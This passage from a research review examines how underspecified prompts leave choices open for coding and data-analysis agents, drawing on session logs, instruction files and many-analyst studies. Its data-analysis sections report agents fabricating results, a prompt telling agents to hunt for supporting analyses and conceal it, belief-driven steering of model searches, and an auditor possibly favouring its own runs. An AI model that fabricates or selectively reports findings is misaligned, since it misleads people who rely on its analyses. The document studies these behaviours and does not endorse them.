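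The 72 prompts can't show how common such omissions are in prompts generally, because all 72 had failed. Suppose developers write 1,000 prompts, of which 600 omit a value or a type. If 60 of those 600 fail and 10 of the other 400 fail, the omission appears in 86 percent of the failed prompts but only 60 percent of all prompts, and 90 percent of the prompts with the omission worked. A request such as "write javadoc", which asks for standard documentation, gives almost no detail about how to do it, and developers may be happy with whatever they get. To measure prevalence, someone would also have to apply the same five categories to prompts that succeeded.

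Hindsight also inflates the counts, because a reader who has seen the edit the developer wanted can nearly always find something in it that the prompt did not mention. Most of the cases came from developers who had repeated a prompt word for word, and these developers may write more tersely than their colleagues.

### Unclear instructions in whole sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from ordinary sessions instead of known failures, collecting 20,574 conversations between developers and coding agents in 1,639 public projects. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed poorly supported episodes, leaving 16,118.

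GPT-5.4 labeled an underspecified instruction as a cause of 15.4 percent of the episodes, and of 44.1 percent of those in which the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In one such misreading, the developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls.

More often, in 36.5 percent of episodes, agents failed to follow instructions that the developer had given clearly. In another 26.9 percent, the model could not determine a cause. These labels are rough, since two researchers who labeled the same sample agreed on the causes only 65 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their final labels 72 percent of the time.

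If the 15.4 percent is about right, an unclear instruction led to a visible objection about once in every eight sessions. Most episodes of any kind only wasted effort and reduced trust, and just 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. But the conversations don't show when a developer quietly fixed the code or never noticed the problem, or when an agent filled a gap correctly. The figure therefore measures how often omissions cause trouble that developers mention, and developers probably leave things out far more often than that.

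### Short prompts and long runs

Session logs also show how much work an agent does after each request. Researchers usually count this work in tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered logs from developers who agreed to publish them. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged the daily use of Claude Code and Codex by 43 developers. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected the public records of GitHub's cloud agents, which work on GitHub's machines and return a pull request.

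| Logs | Requests | Tool calls | Average per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 229,000 | 2.0 million | 8.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | about 39,000 | 433,000 | 10.8 |
| Richards and colleagues | 636,000 | 28.5 million | 45.6 |

The amount of work per request varied widely around the averages. In the logs of the 43 developers, the median request led to two tool calls, and at least a quarter led to none. One request in ten led to 30 or more, and one in a hundred led to at least 113. A typical message is therefore a question or a small step, and a few long runs account for most of the calls.

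Cloud agents make more calls partly because they take on a larger unit of work. A developer assigns an issue or leaves a comment, and the agent works alone until it opens or updates a pull request. It also starts in a fresh environment each time, and about one call in seven is for setup or tracking progress. Some runs are started by a failed automatic check or a security alert, without a written request from a person.

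It is harder to find out how much the developers wrote. Baumann and colleagues relate the number of characters in prompts to the number of lines of code that developers kept, but this doesn't show how long an ordinary prompt is. Richards and colleagues published the prompts they collected but did not report their length.

One developer's records do include word counts. In *Codified Context*, Vasilopoulos (2026) describes building a 108,000-line multiplayer game with Claude Code over 70 days of part-time work. Vasilopoulos, whose background is mainly in chemistry, sent 2,801 prompts, more than 80 percent of which had at most 100 words. The agent took about six turns per prompt, and the finished program has about 39 lines of code per prompt.

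But these prompts were short partly because the agent could also draw on the project's instructions and notes, so anyone who read only the prompts would greatly underestimate how much it had been told. The project had accumulated about 26,200 lines of these, almost a quarter as many lines as the program itself. The agent loaded 660 of them at the start of every session and looked up the rest when it needed them.

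### What standing files settle

Many projects keep such instructions in a single file, like AGENTS.md, that the harness loads into every session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined 621 versions of these files from about 300 projects. A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, an average of 24 per version. It classified 14 of the 24 as explicit and as describing a concrete action an agent could take. In a sample checked by hand, 96 percent of the candidates were real instructions.

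The median file had 638 words. A developer who types a 100-word prompt in a project with a file that long gives the agent more than 700 words, most of them written earlier for other tasks.

The files cover some kinds of choice much more than others. Of the explicit and concrete instructions, 43 percent were about implementation details, 14 percent about testing and 11 percent about documentation. Only 1.4 percent were about security and 0.4 percent about performance.

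Agents don't always respect a choice that has been written down. Voria and colleagues turned many of the instructions into automatic checks and ran them on code that agents had written while the files were in force. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never.

Vasilopoulos describes a written rule that seems to have worked. The game stores permanent progress on disk and temporary state in memory, and an agent that confuses the two can make a temporary bonus permanent. A 283-line document explains the difference. Agents consulted it in 74 sessions over four weeks, and no bugs in saving the game followed. Without a comparison, we can't know how many bugs the document prevented, but five later features depended on this separation and none of the prompts had to explain it again.

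### Why a tool call is not a decision

An agent that makes nine or 45 tool calls per request is not making nine or 45 decisions for the user, because most calls settle nothing the user would care about. Suppose an agent that receives the backup request lists the backup folder, opens the program that makes the backups, searches it for the date format, writes the script and runs it. Only the fourth call determines how the script behaves, and in that call the agent settles all eight questions that the request left open. If the agent had read 30 more files first, it would have made seven times as many calls but no more choices on the user's behalf.

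In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, edits and new files made up 16 percent of tool calls, or about 1.4 per prompt. Reading and searching made up another 23 percent, and shell commands, such as listing folders, running builds and recording changes in version control, made up more than 45 percent. Many prompts also required no program design. The most common specific purpose of a prompt, at 18 percent, was to understand existing code, while 12 percent of prompts asked for new code.

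Counting edits or lines is a poor way to measure how many consequential decisions an agent made, because a single edit may correct a spelling mistake or determine whether a company's customer records survive a crash. Whether a decision is consequential depends on what the user would reject, and logs of the agent's actions don't record that until the user objects.

### Same features, different architecture

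Researchers have studied the decisions more directly by keeping a program's required features fixed and looking at what else changes. Many of these choices concern architecture, the way a program divides its work among parts and controls how they share data. Two programs with different architectures can behave identically when finished, yet one may be much harder to change a year later.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer* reports a small experiment of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the same application three times from a prompt that listed only its features, and three times from one that also described the intended architecture in prose. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) gives these average scores from a judge, out of 10:

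| | Features only | Features and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the intended architecture | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Respects the constraints | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Completeness | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Code quality | 7.3 | 9.0 |

When the prompt listed only features, the agent still built a working demonstration in which every required address responded. However, it placed the application's functions side by side with one shared data store, while the fuller prompt called for separate services that exchange messages. Runs with the two prompts used almost the same amount of text, so the amount of work gave no indication that guidance was missing.

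The scores in the first two rows partly reflect the test's design, because the judge compared the result with a plan that the agent had never seen. A score of 3 shows that the agent's choices differed from the plan, but doesn't show that they were bad. For a small application, many engineers would prefer the simpler design. The experiment does show that a complete list of features can leave the whole structure of a program open, and that an agent will choose a structure without comment.

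A prompt's wording can also influence a system's structure without specifying a design. According to Sagenschneider's *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026), Konrad and colleagues showed that differently worded prompts for the same task produce structurally different systems. They call this "vibe architecting". *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites them for the related argument that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews.

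Sagenschneider measured the effect of wording over a long series of changes. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 60 requests in a row, each adding or revising a business rule in a sample veterinary clinic application. It worked on two versions of the application. In the version built with Spring, a common framework, an agent adds a rule by inserting code into an existing function. In the version built with the OfficeFloor framework, each rule becomes a new function in a chain.

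The agent worked under four kinds of instruction. It received the request alone, or with a paragraph asking for well-structured code, or with an automatic quality check that could demand a revision, or with the exact formula for scoring the structure. Each combination of framework and instruction had ten runs. For each measure of the resulting code, Sagenschneider calculated how far the instructions had moved it:

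$$S = \frac{\max_c \mu_c - \min_c \mu_c}{\bar{\mu}}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average under instruction $c$ and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of those four values. For example, the number of independent paths through the program averaged 652, 694, 646 and 642 in the Spring version, so $S$ is 52 divided by 658.5, or about 8 percent.

Measures of total complexity changed about equally in the two versions. Measures of how the complexity was distributed, such as how much of it was concentrated in a few files, changed 2.7 to 10 times as much in the Spring version as in the other. The instructions influenced how the code was arranged much more when the framework left the arrangement open.

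Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor, and the test covers only one part of one application, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison between the frameworks. More generally, an existing codebase can plausibly settle choices that the prompt leaves open. The same ten-word request may leave many choices to make in an empty folder and few in a mature project with firm conventions.

Stating the architecture can also make agents perform worse. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites an experiment in which adding structural constraints, such as required layers, lowered the share of tests that agents passed by an average of 27 percentage points.

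These experiments show that a group of choices exists and that wording affects it, but none measures how many decisions there are. They also provide little evidence about whether the choices matter to a given user. For example, someone who needs a demonstration by Friday will accept either architecture, but a team that expects to maintain the program for ten years may not.

### Points where two next steps make sense

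In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for points within a run where an agent could reasonably have done something else, in order to collect better training data. The model GLM-5.1 attempted 300 software issues five times each. On 51 of them, some attempts succeeded and others failed. The researchers excluded eight of these because the failed attempt had timed out or crashed, which left 43.

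For each issue, they took one successful and one failed attempt with similar approaches. A language model found the first meaningful difference between the two. It then judged, without being told which attempt had succeeded, whether the situations were comparable and whether both next steps were defensible given the information the agent had at the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol found such a point in 26 of the 43 issues, and GLM-5.1 found one in 31. In 20 issues, both models found one. This overlap is weak evidence, because unrelated verdicts would still overlap on about 19 issues (26 × 31 / 43 ≈ 18.7). No person checked whether the steps were equally sensible.

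The audit also looked for at most one point per issue, so it can't show how many points a run contains. Unlike the choices in the backup request, most of the choices it found concern how the agent works rather than what the user gets. Li and colleagues describe an agent that has just edited a file in a Rust project and can either run the tests or go on reading. The choice may affect whether the agent succeeds, but a user who receives a correct program won't care which step came first.

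To count the consequential decisions behind a coding request directly, people would have to go through an agent's finished work, list the alternatives it could have chosen, and ask the user which would have been unacceptable. Like the requirements for the backup script, the list would have no natural end. For now, any figure for the number of these decisions is an assumption, and calculations based on it are useful mainly for showing how the quantities are related.

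### If every gap has to be filled correctly

Suppose a request has 20 unstated requirements and an agent meets each of them 90 percent of the time. If misses are independent, the probability that a result meets all 20 is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The average result meets 18 of the 20, but only about one result in eight meets them all. The agent would have to meet each one 96.6 percent of the time to have an even chance of meeting all 20.

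Independence is a poor assumption here. The same average of 18 can go with very different chances of a fully acceptable result:

| How the misses fall | All 20 met |
|---|---|
| Independently, with every requirement at 90% | 12% |
| Half of the requests are easy to read (99% for each requirement), half are hard (81%) | 42% |
| The agent always meets 18 and never meets the other two | 0% |
| All the misses fall in the same tenth of the runs | 90% |

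Misses tend to cluster when requirements depend on a shared choice. If the backup script looks in the wrong folder, it will delete the wrong files, keep the wrong newest backup and write a misleading log. Because the misses are concentrated in some runs, more of the other runs are entirely correct than the formula predicts. Requests also vary in how much a reader can infer from them, which has a similar effect.

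Other dependencies work against the user. Yang and colleagues found that requirements can compete. A model that always interprets an instruction the same way may also miss the same two requirements every time.

Session logs can't show which row of the table is closest to ordinary work. Baumann and colleagues report that users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, but a complaint may concern a plain bug, and silence may mean that the user hasn't found the problem yet. Users can also correct a miss in their next message, so a first result that falls short on two points out of 20 may take only a minute or two to fix, if the user notices them.

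### Twelve choices fit in a sentence

Suppose a request leaves 12 choices open, a few more than the backup request, and each has two possible answers. There are $2^{12}$, or 4,096, combinations of answers. Picking one of them takes

$$\log_2 4096 = 12$$

bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Three letters of the alphabet can form 17,576 different codes, so a three-letter code would be more than enough.

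Ordinary English is less compact because readers can predict much of it. A common estimate is that it carries about one bit per letter. A ten-word sentence has around 50 letters, so it can carry about 50 bits, roughly four times the 12 bits needed. If each choice had ten possible answers instead of two, the total would be about 40 bits, which would still fit.

A three-letter code works only if the user and the agent both have the list of 12 questions and know which answer each code stands for. Without the list, the user has to name each choice before answering it, as in "measure age by the date in the file name". Twelve such phrases take perhaps 100 words, which still fits in an ordinary prompt. Users therefore usually leave a choice unstated because they do not want to make the effort or do not know that the choice exists, and rarely because they lack room.

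The requests at Google suggest that effort is one reason developers leave details out. About 7 percent of roughly 100,000 requests repeated the previous prompt word for word, although the tool's interface asked developers for specific details. Developers who changed a prompt usually changed little, and after rejecting an edit, they most often started typing the code themselves. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers weigh the effort of writing a better prompt against what they expect to gain from it. For an edit of a few lines, typing the code by hand may well be quicker.

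Not knowing that a choice exists seems to matter more in longer projects. While building the multiplayer game, Vasilopoulos had an agent write the code that keeps an in-game shop synchronized between players. The agent sent every message by a fast method that sometimes loses messages. This suited the rapidly changing parts of the game, but when the message that closed the shop got lost, the shop stayed on a player's screen. Vasilopoulos then switched every message to a reliable method, but the constant updates of cursor positions used too much bandwidth. The game needed the fast method for some messages and the reliable one for the rest.

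That answer takes one sentence to write, but Vasilopoulos could not have put it in the first prompt, because the choice became apparent only after two failures. Experienced network programmers would probably have anticipated it, so the number of choices a user can settle in advance depends on what the user knows. SWE-INTERACT based its simulated user on experienced developers, the most common type of user in the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected. Even these developers specify many details only when they correct the agent's work.

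An agent could list the choices it is about to make, and the user could then answer in a few words. Agents rarely do this. In the same logs, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns. Agents asked more often when the prompt called for writing code (6.8 percent of turns) than when it called for explaining or testing code (2.7 percent).

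## Choices left open in data analysis and research (2026)

Open choices are easier to study in data analysis than in programming because every analysis of the same question ends in a number that researchers can compare. These numbers varied widely among human analysts before anyone gave the work to agents. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence that they do and nine did not. According to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), the estimated odds of a red card ranged from 11 percent lower for dark-skinned players to nearly three times as high.

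Larger studies had similar results. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, and the teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The factors Breznau and colleagues could identify explained only 2.6 percent of the variation. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had 164 finance teams test six hypotheses about a market. The spread between the teams' results was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. According to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), that study took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work.

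### The garden of forking paths

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken (2013) describe the choices behind an analysis as a "garden of forking paths". Each choice is a fork, and each complete analysis follows one path. Here are four choices that someone might face with the soccer data:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| What else to adjust for (covariates) | Nothing; position; position and league; position, league and height | 4 |
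| Players without a skin-tone rating | Exclude them; estimate a rating; treat them as a separate group | 3 |
| Model | Linear; logistic | 2 |
| Standard errors, which measure how far chance could move the estimate | Treat all records as independent; allow for repeated records of a player; allow for repeated players and referees | 3 |

These four choices give 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 analyses, and a fifth choice with three options would give 216. But if the model and the covariates hardly affect the result, the 72 analyses give only about nine distinct answers.

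Gelman and Loken argued that a p-value can mislead even when an analyst runs a single test, if the analyst chose that test after looking at the data. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. It doesn't account for the possibility that, with slightly different data, the same analyst would have excluded different players and run another test.

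### Nearly 5,000 analyses by agents

In February 2026, Bertran and colleagues had agents do this kind of work on the soccer data, a randomized trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and US election surveys. The agents used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news have policy positions that better match the political label they give themselves.

The standard prompt described the agent as an expert statistician with a PhD and called for a publication-quality analysis. The agent had to document its choices and not invent results. The task also specified the quantity to estimate, which for soccer was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark- and light-skinned players. The agent decided how to clean the data, what to adjust for, which model to use and how to handle missing values. At the end, it had to say whether its analysis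 supported the hypothesis.

Bertran and colleagues ran four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family, under five versions of the prompt, which they call personas. One was the neutral prompt above. Another described the hypothesis as probably false, and a third described it as probably true. The remaining two told the agent to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the stronger one also told it not to mention doing so in its report.

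Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited the full record of each run and passed 3,303 of 4,946 (67 percent). The rejected runs had faults such as made-up results or the wrong target quantity. Sonnet was also one of the four analysts, and its runs were rejected least often (18 percent), so it may have favored its own work. Bertran and colleagues classified the agents' choices using categories prepared for each dataset, such as the number of covariates and the type of regression.

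Even among the runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. On all three questions, conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis often differed between runs. The share of runs that found support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most insistent prompt than under the skeptical one, depending on the dataset. Results also differed between models given the same persona, mainly on the soccer and programming questions. The audit narrowed the differences between personas but didn't remove them.

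The 34 to 66 points are poor evidence of how agents fill gaps, because the insistent prompt specified which answer to find. Describing the hypothesis as likely or unlikely made only a modest difference. The disagreement between runs with the same prompt is more relevant to underspecification, since differences in instructions cannot explain it.

### How a belief affects the search

A stated belief can have a larger effect when the agent has many chances to act on it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, a short paragraph expressing a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for welfare or that it strengthens it. They also told every agent to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, could see the earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models to report.

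The four questions were about immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria, with 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs. On all four, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results. For immigration, the gap was 72 percent as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views.

The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents decided what to try next. When simple models showed a negative association, an agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence, while one with the opposite belief attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. The final selection widened the gap further. A gap about 40 percent as large appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship.

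Most of these analyses had no obvious fault. Another model, GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 final analyses, and at least two of three human reviewers passed 31 of 40 sampled analyses. But the reviewers saw only a structured summary of each analysis, and the human reviewers agreed with each other only weakly. A pass therefore means that a reader of a typical paper would probably not object to the analysis, which may still be wrong.

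### A third of the choices were not on the list

Any count of choices depends on the method used to find them. In September, Balaji and colleagues reexamined the soccer analyses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced for Bertran and colleagues. The original classification had identified 1,120 choices in 207 analyses, but 33 percent of those choices, about 370, did not fit any of its 21 categories. Counting only the choices that fit a category would have given about 750.

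ForkSCOPE, the system that Balaji and colleagues built, starts without a list. A language model goes through each program line by line, extracts every analytic action and links it to the written report. It then groups actions that do the same thing into options, and options that exclude each other into forks. Two actions belong to different forks if one competent analyst could do both in the same script. Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the agents' analyses and to the scripts of 19 human teams.

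| Method of counting | Analyses | Choices found | Average per analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only choices on the list | 207 | about 750 | 3.6 |
| All choices in the original records | 207 | 1,120 | 5.4 |
| Actions extracted by ForkSCOPE | 223 | 3,946 | 17.7 |

The analyses in the three rows are almost the same, yet the average differs by a factor of five. A fixed list misses unanticipated kinds of choice. Of the decisions ForkSCOPE found most often, 60 percent had no counterpart on a shorter list of 11 that Bertran and colleagues curated. Several of these missing decisions occurred in more than half of the analyses.

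A higher count is not necessarily better, because a system that examines every action also records trivial ones. ForkSCOPE grouped the 3,946 actions into 777 options at 317 forks, but it keeps items separate when a match is uncertain, so Balaji and colleagues expect the option and fork counts to be too high. Human raters also found forks that combined two choices, such as which variable to include and how to transform it. When the grouping step was repeated on identical input, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. The common forks were much more stable. All 40 forks that occurred in more than ten analyses in one build also appeared in a second, independent build.

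The agents' final reports mentioned about 64 percent of the decisions in their code, and the human teams' reports mentioned about 53 percent. Counting decisions from the reports alone would therefore miss more than a third of them.

### Choices that vary and choices that change the conclusion

Analysts may differ on a choice that has no effect on the conclusion, or all make the same choice where a different one could change it. Bertran and colleagues plotted each run's choices below its estimate, so readers can see which choices tend to accompany high or low results. They did not calculate how much each choice contributed.

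Balaji and colleagues first looked for variation. They called a fork "pivotal" if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and its effective number of options exceeded 1.5. If a share $s_i$ of the analyses took option $i$, that number is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

An even split between two options gives 2, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 1.2. Seventeen forks met both conditions.

"Pivotal" is a misleading name for these forks. The formula counts not reaching the fork as another option, so if half of the analyses reach a fork and all make the same choice there, $N$ is 2. A fork therefore qualifies whenever between 25 and 78 percent of analyses reach it, even if they all make the same choice. The name also suggests that these forks affect the result, which neither condition measures.

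They tested for such an effect separately by fitting a model to predict each agent's verdict from its choices at 36 forks, then dividing the model's predictive power among the forks. The method of calculating standard errors accounted for by far the largest share. The handling of players with missing or medium skin-tone ratings also mattered. On analyses not used to fit the model, the choices explained 29 percent of the variation in verdicts but only 8 percent in effect sizes. This makes sense because a different standard error can make a result significant without changing the estimate.

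The analyses came from all five personas, though, so the persona may have influenced both the choices and the verdict. An agent told to find support, for example, might pick a favorable standard error and also announce support whatever it found. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigned the choices at random, so the scores do not prove that changing a choice would change the verdict.

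For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues kept 4,392 analyses that passed review, of which 71 percent gave a negative estimate. Holding the other recorded choices constant, the odds of a positive estimate were about five times as high for analyses that measured immigration by new arrivals, and 89 percent lower for those that measured it by the number of immigrants already in the country. A classifier given only a description of the choices could usually tell positive results from negative ones, scoring 0.92 where 0.5 is chance. That score is probably too high, because an agent's successive models are often near copies, and Miao and colleagues did not keep analyses from the same agent together when they divided them between training and testing.

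In November Gao and Xiao published results from 150 Claude Code agents that had tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading in SPY, a fund that tracks large US companies. The instructions told each agent to choose its own measure and estimate its average change per year. The table shows the spread of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points per year, before and after grouping agents by the most influential choice:

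| Hypothesis | Spread | Most influential choice | Variance it explains | Spread within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% | 0.11–0.25 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% | 0.003–0.11 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% | 1.35–2.59* |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% | 0.005–0.12 |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% | 1.45–2.73 |
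| Realized spread | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% | 1.26–3.26 |

*One group of six agents had a spread of 6.98.

The first two rows show that a choice can explain much of the variation in estimates without changing the conclusion. For the quoted spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, whether agents used logarithms explained most of the disagreement. But the median estimate was a fall of 6.2 percent a year, and a difference of half a point would not change the conclusion. For trading volume, agents that counted dollars typically found a rise of 6.1 percent a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 percent. All of these estimates were statistically significant, so readers could not tell from the p-values that the direction depended on how volume was measured.

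All 150 agents fitted a trend line, so their results could not show the effect of that choice. In the earlier finance study, 58 percent of the human teams had worked with relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao suspect that the instruction to report an average yearly change encouraged the agents to fit a trend line. Richter and Papadakis found that repeated samples of code also cannot show the effect of a choice they all share.

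### Changing one choice across a whole set of analyses

Gao and Xiao addressed part of this problem by having one agent list the alternatives instead of relying on many agents to find them by chance. In each of ten published studies from a management journal, the agent identified 10 to 28 decisions with 138 to 266 options in total. A second agent judged which options were valid and picked the four to eight decisions that seemed most consequential. A program then ran the combinations.

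They counted a conclusion as surviving in an analysis if the effect had the published direction and a p-value below 0.05. They measured a decision's influence by comparing how often the conclusion survived under each of its options. For example, one study's conclusion survived in 58 percent of the analyses with the published definition of the outcome and 2 percent of those with another definition, a difference of 56 percentage points. In the eight studies whose conclusion survived in at least one analysis, the most influential decision made a difference of 15 to 93 points.

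This is stronger evidence than comparing agents' chosen analyses, because the program combines each choice with the others and no persona decides which ones go together. It still depends on the agent's list and the second agent's judgments. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the procedure, it agreed with the original verdict on six of the ten studies. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. In the fourth, the first procedure had adjusted for an existing trend throughout, but Sol never proposed that adjustment, and survival rose from 10 to 46 percent.

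Four to eight decisions per study is the closest anyone has come to a count of the consequential decisions in a research task. But an agent selected them before seeing the results, so the figure covers the decisions the agent thought worth testing, some of which may have had no effect.

### Is the spread honest uncertainty?

One could reply that none of this shows a fault in the instructions, because many research questions have several defensible answers and dictating one analysis would hide the disagreement. Gao and Xiao similarly argue that many empirical questions have no single best analysis, and that if agents all converged on one, a hidden dependence on the models' shared preferences would replace visible disagreement.

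The trading-volume result does not fit this reply. Fewer shares changed hands each year, but the price of a share rose, so the dollar value of trading went up. Both findings are correct, but they answer different questions. Someone who wanted the number of shares would reject the dollar figure, so "count shares" was an unstated requirement. Adding those two words to the instruction would remove nearly all the spread.

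A small spread would not have shown that the instruction was clear, either. In a parallel test with OpenAI's Codex, 34 of 35 agents counted shares, and the spread fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points. The models' habits changed between the tests, but uncertainty about the market was the same. Among Claude's models, 87 percent of Sonnet agents measured market efficiency by one method, while all the Opus agents used another.

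Other parts of the spread come from errors or bias. Bertran and colleagues' auditor rejected a third of the runs, and the validating agents in Gao and Xiao's ten assessments rejected 281 of 1,857 proposed options. Miao and colleagues still found a gap between opposing beliefs after telling every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. A more precise question would not remove all of the bias, because an agent can still choose covariates and models that favor its belief.

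Estimates of market efficiency still varied widely among agents that had made the same main choice. In the ten published studies, models disagreed about which significance test to use where statisticians could defend several. If a user would accept any of those tests, the instruction isn't missing a requirement. The user should still ask for several analyses, because a single one would make the answer look more certain than it is.

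Discussion among the agents did not settle which analysis was best. After written reviews from other agents, 42 percent of the market analysts changed a measure, but the spread hardly changed. When they saw the five highest-rated reports, 87 percent of those counting dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those counting shares switched to dollars. The agents were apparently copying whatever report they had seen, so the exchange could not replace knowing what the user wanted.

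Bertran and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study, which left open only the choices the team had not written down. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so those remaining choices had little effect on the estimates. But the test covered only one team, and the agents may have known the published result.

Miao and colleagues propose a way to measure the uncertainty that comes from choosing an analysis. Their m-value shows how unusual a reported result $t_0$ is among the results $T$ of other acceptable analyses of the same data:

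$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

If 20 of 1,000 analyses give a result as low as the reported one or lower, $m$ is 0.04. In the immigration study, 13.5 percent of 897 human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent that random selection would produce. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting. Another possible reason is that about 20 percent of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

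The middle 95 percent of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own margin of error. The agents could choose among six measures of support for welfare and several measures of immigration, and a country's new arrivals may well affect opinion differently from its existing immigrant population. Part of the range therefore comes from ambiguity in the question rather than uncertainty about the answer, and the person asking could remove that part by specifying which effect they meant.

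### Gaps in descriptions of research methods

In September, *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find such gaps before anyone writes code. Its benchmark has 660 descriptions of research methods, mostly in machine learning, each with one known gap. Only 163 of the gaps are real: 121 come from questions that people raised about published code on GitHub, and 42 from reports by researchers who tried to reproduce a paper. Ma and colleagues made the other 497 by altering one detail in a complete description.

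A description is incomplete, by their definition, if two competent programmers could build materially different methods from it and have no evidence of which one was intended. Routine details such as random seeds do not count. They sorted the gaps into three types with ten categories:

| Type | What is unclear, missing or in conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Definitions; procedures | Several agents update in random order, but it is unclear whether the order is drawn once or anew each round |
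| Incompleteness | Procedures; model structure; data preparation; evaluation; how to choose settings | A language model judges the results, but the paper omits its version and prompt |
| Inconsistency | Objectives; model designs; formal definitions | The paper and its code combine the same two lists of numbers differently |

Most of the real gaps were ambiguities, while missing information was more common among the artificial ones. Neither set shows how often papers have gaps. Ma and colleagues kept a real gap only if someone had noticed it and it had a clear answer, so the real set excludes gaps that every reader filled without noticing.

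They gave 13 models three tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on the real gaps in all three:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, real gaps | Other 12 models, real gaps | GPT-5.6 Sol, artificial gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a description is complete | 67.5 | 30.0–59.3 | 86.4 |
| Find the gap and classify it correctly | 9.6 | 1.8–6.8 | 12.2 |
| Ask for the missing information, once told of the gap | 80.6 | 53.4–76.8 | 96.2 |

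The scores are out of 100. On the first task, Sol accepted 31 percent of the incomplete descriptions based on real gaps and rejected 34 percent of the complete ones.

The 9.6 score understates how well models find gaps, because an answer also had to match both the type and the category. Sol identified the right gap in 16 percent of the real cases, and in 40 percent of a sample of 50 when it did not have to classify the gap. People did substantially better on the same sample. In two thirds of the real cases, Sol pointed to something else. Some of those answers may have been reasonable objections, since a description can have more than one gap. But Ma and colleagues checked for this and judged 94.5 percent of the intended gaps to be valid and the only main obstacle.

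Sol usually asked good questions when it was told of the gap, scoring 80.6 for asking, but it scored 13.6 when it had to find the gap first. Most of its remaining failures were questions that covered only part of what was missing. For example, it asked which of two inputs should receive extra data, but not about a setting that had to change if the first was chosen. These models had only the text, so they had fewer clues than HiL-Bench's agents, which could discover gaps by exploring files and databases.

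Ma and colleagues also measured how much the missing detail affected the finished program. In 20 artificial cases, supplying it raised the share of programs that passed every test from 45 to 85 percent, and the share that implemented the detail as intended from 30 to 90 percent. Without the detail, nine programs passed every test but only six implemented it as intended, so at least three passed using a different method.
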